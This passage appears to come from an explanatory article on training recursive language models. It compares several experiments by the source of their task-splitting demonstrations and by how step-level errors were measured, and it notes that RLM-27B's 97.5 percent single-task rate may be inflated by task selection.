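RLM-27B solved 97.5 percent of these tasks when given them separately. At that rate, it would complete about 90 percent of chains with only one attempt per task, so recursion recovered much of the loss but not all of it. The 97.5 percent may be somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the tasks because RLM-27B did well on them.

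### Whose steps the models learned

These experiments differ in who or what demonstrated the splits and in how closely the researchers measured errors.

| Training | Source of the splits | Did the training commands come from the model's own runs? | Was error per step measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on reading tasks | A larger model | No, but its starting model answered the subcalls | Only the demonstrator's formatting slips |
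| Go and logic puzzles | A search program | No | No, only whole searches and final answers |
| Last-digit arithmetic | A program | No | Per token, on problems like those in training |
| Qwen3-30B on short tasks | The model's own trial and error | Yes | For subcalls in OOLONG |
| RLM-27B on synthetic tasks | A stronger model's program, given as a hint | No, the runs used hints that it lacks in use | No, only results for whole tasks |

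Unlike DAgger, none of them had a demonstrator correct commands that the student had worded badly. *Recursive Language Models* predicts that getting the best performance from such systems will require much larger training runs, ideally on attempts that the student makes as it learns.
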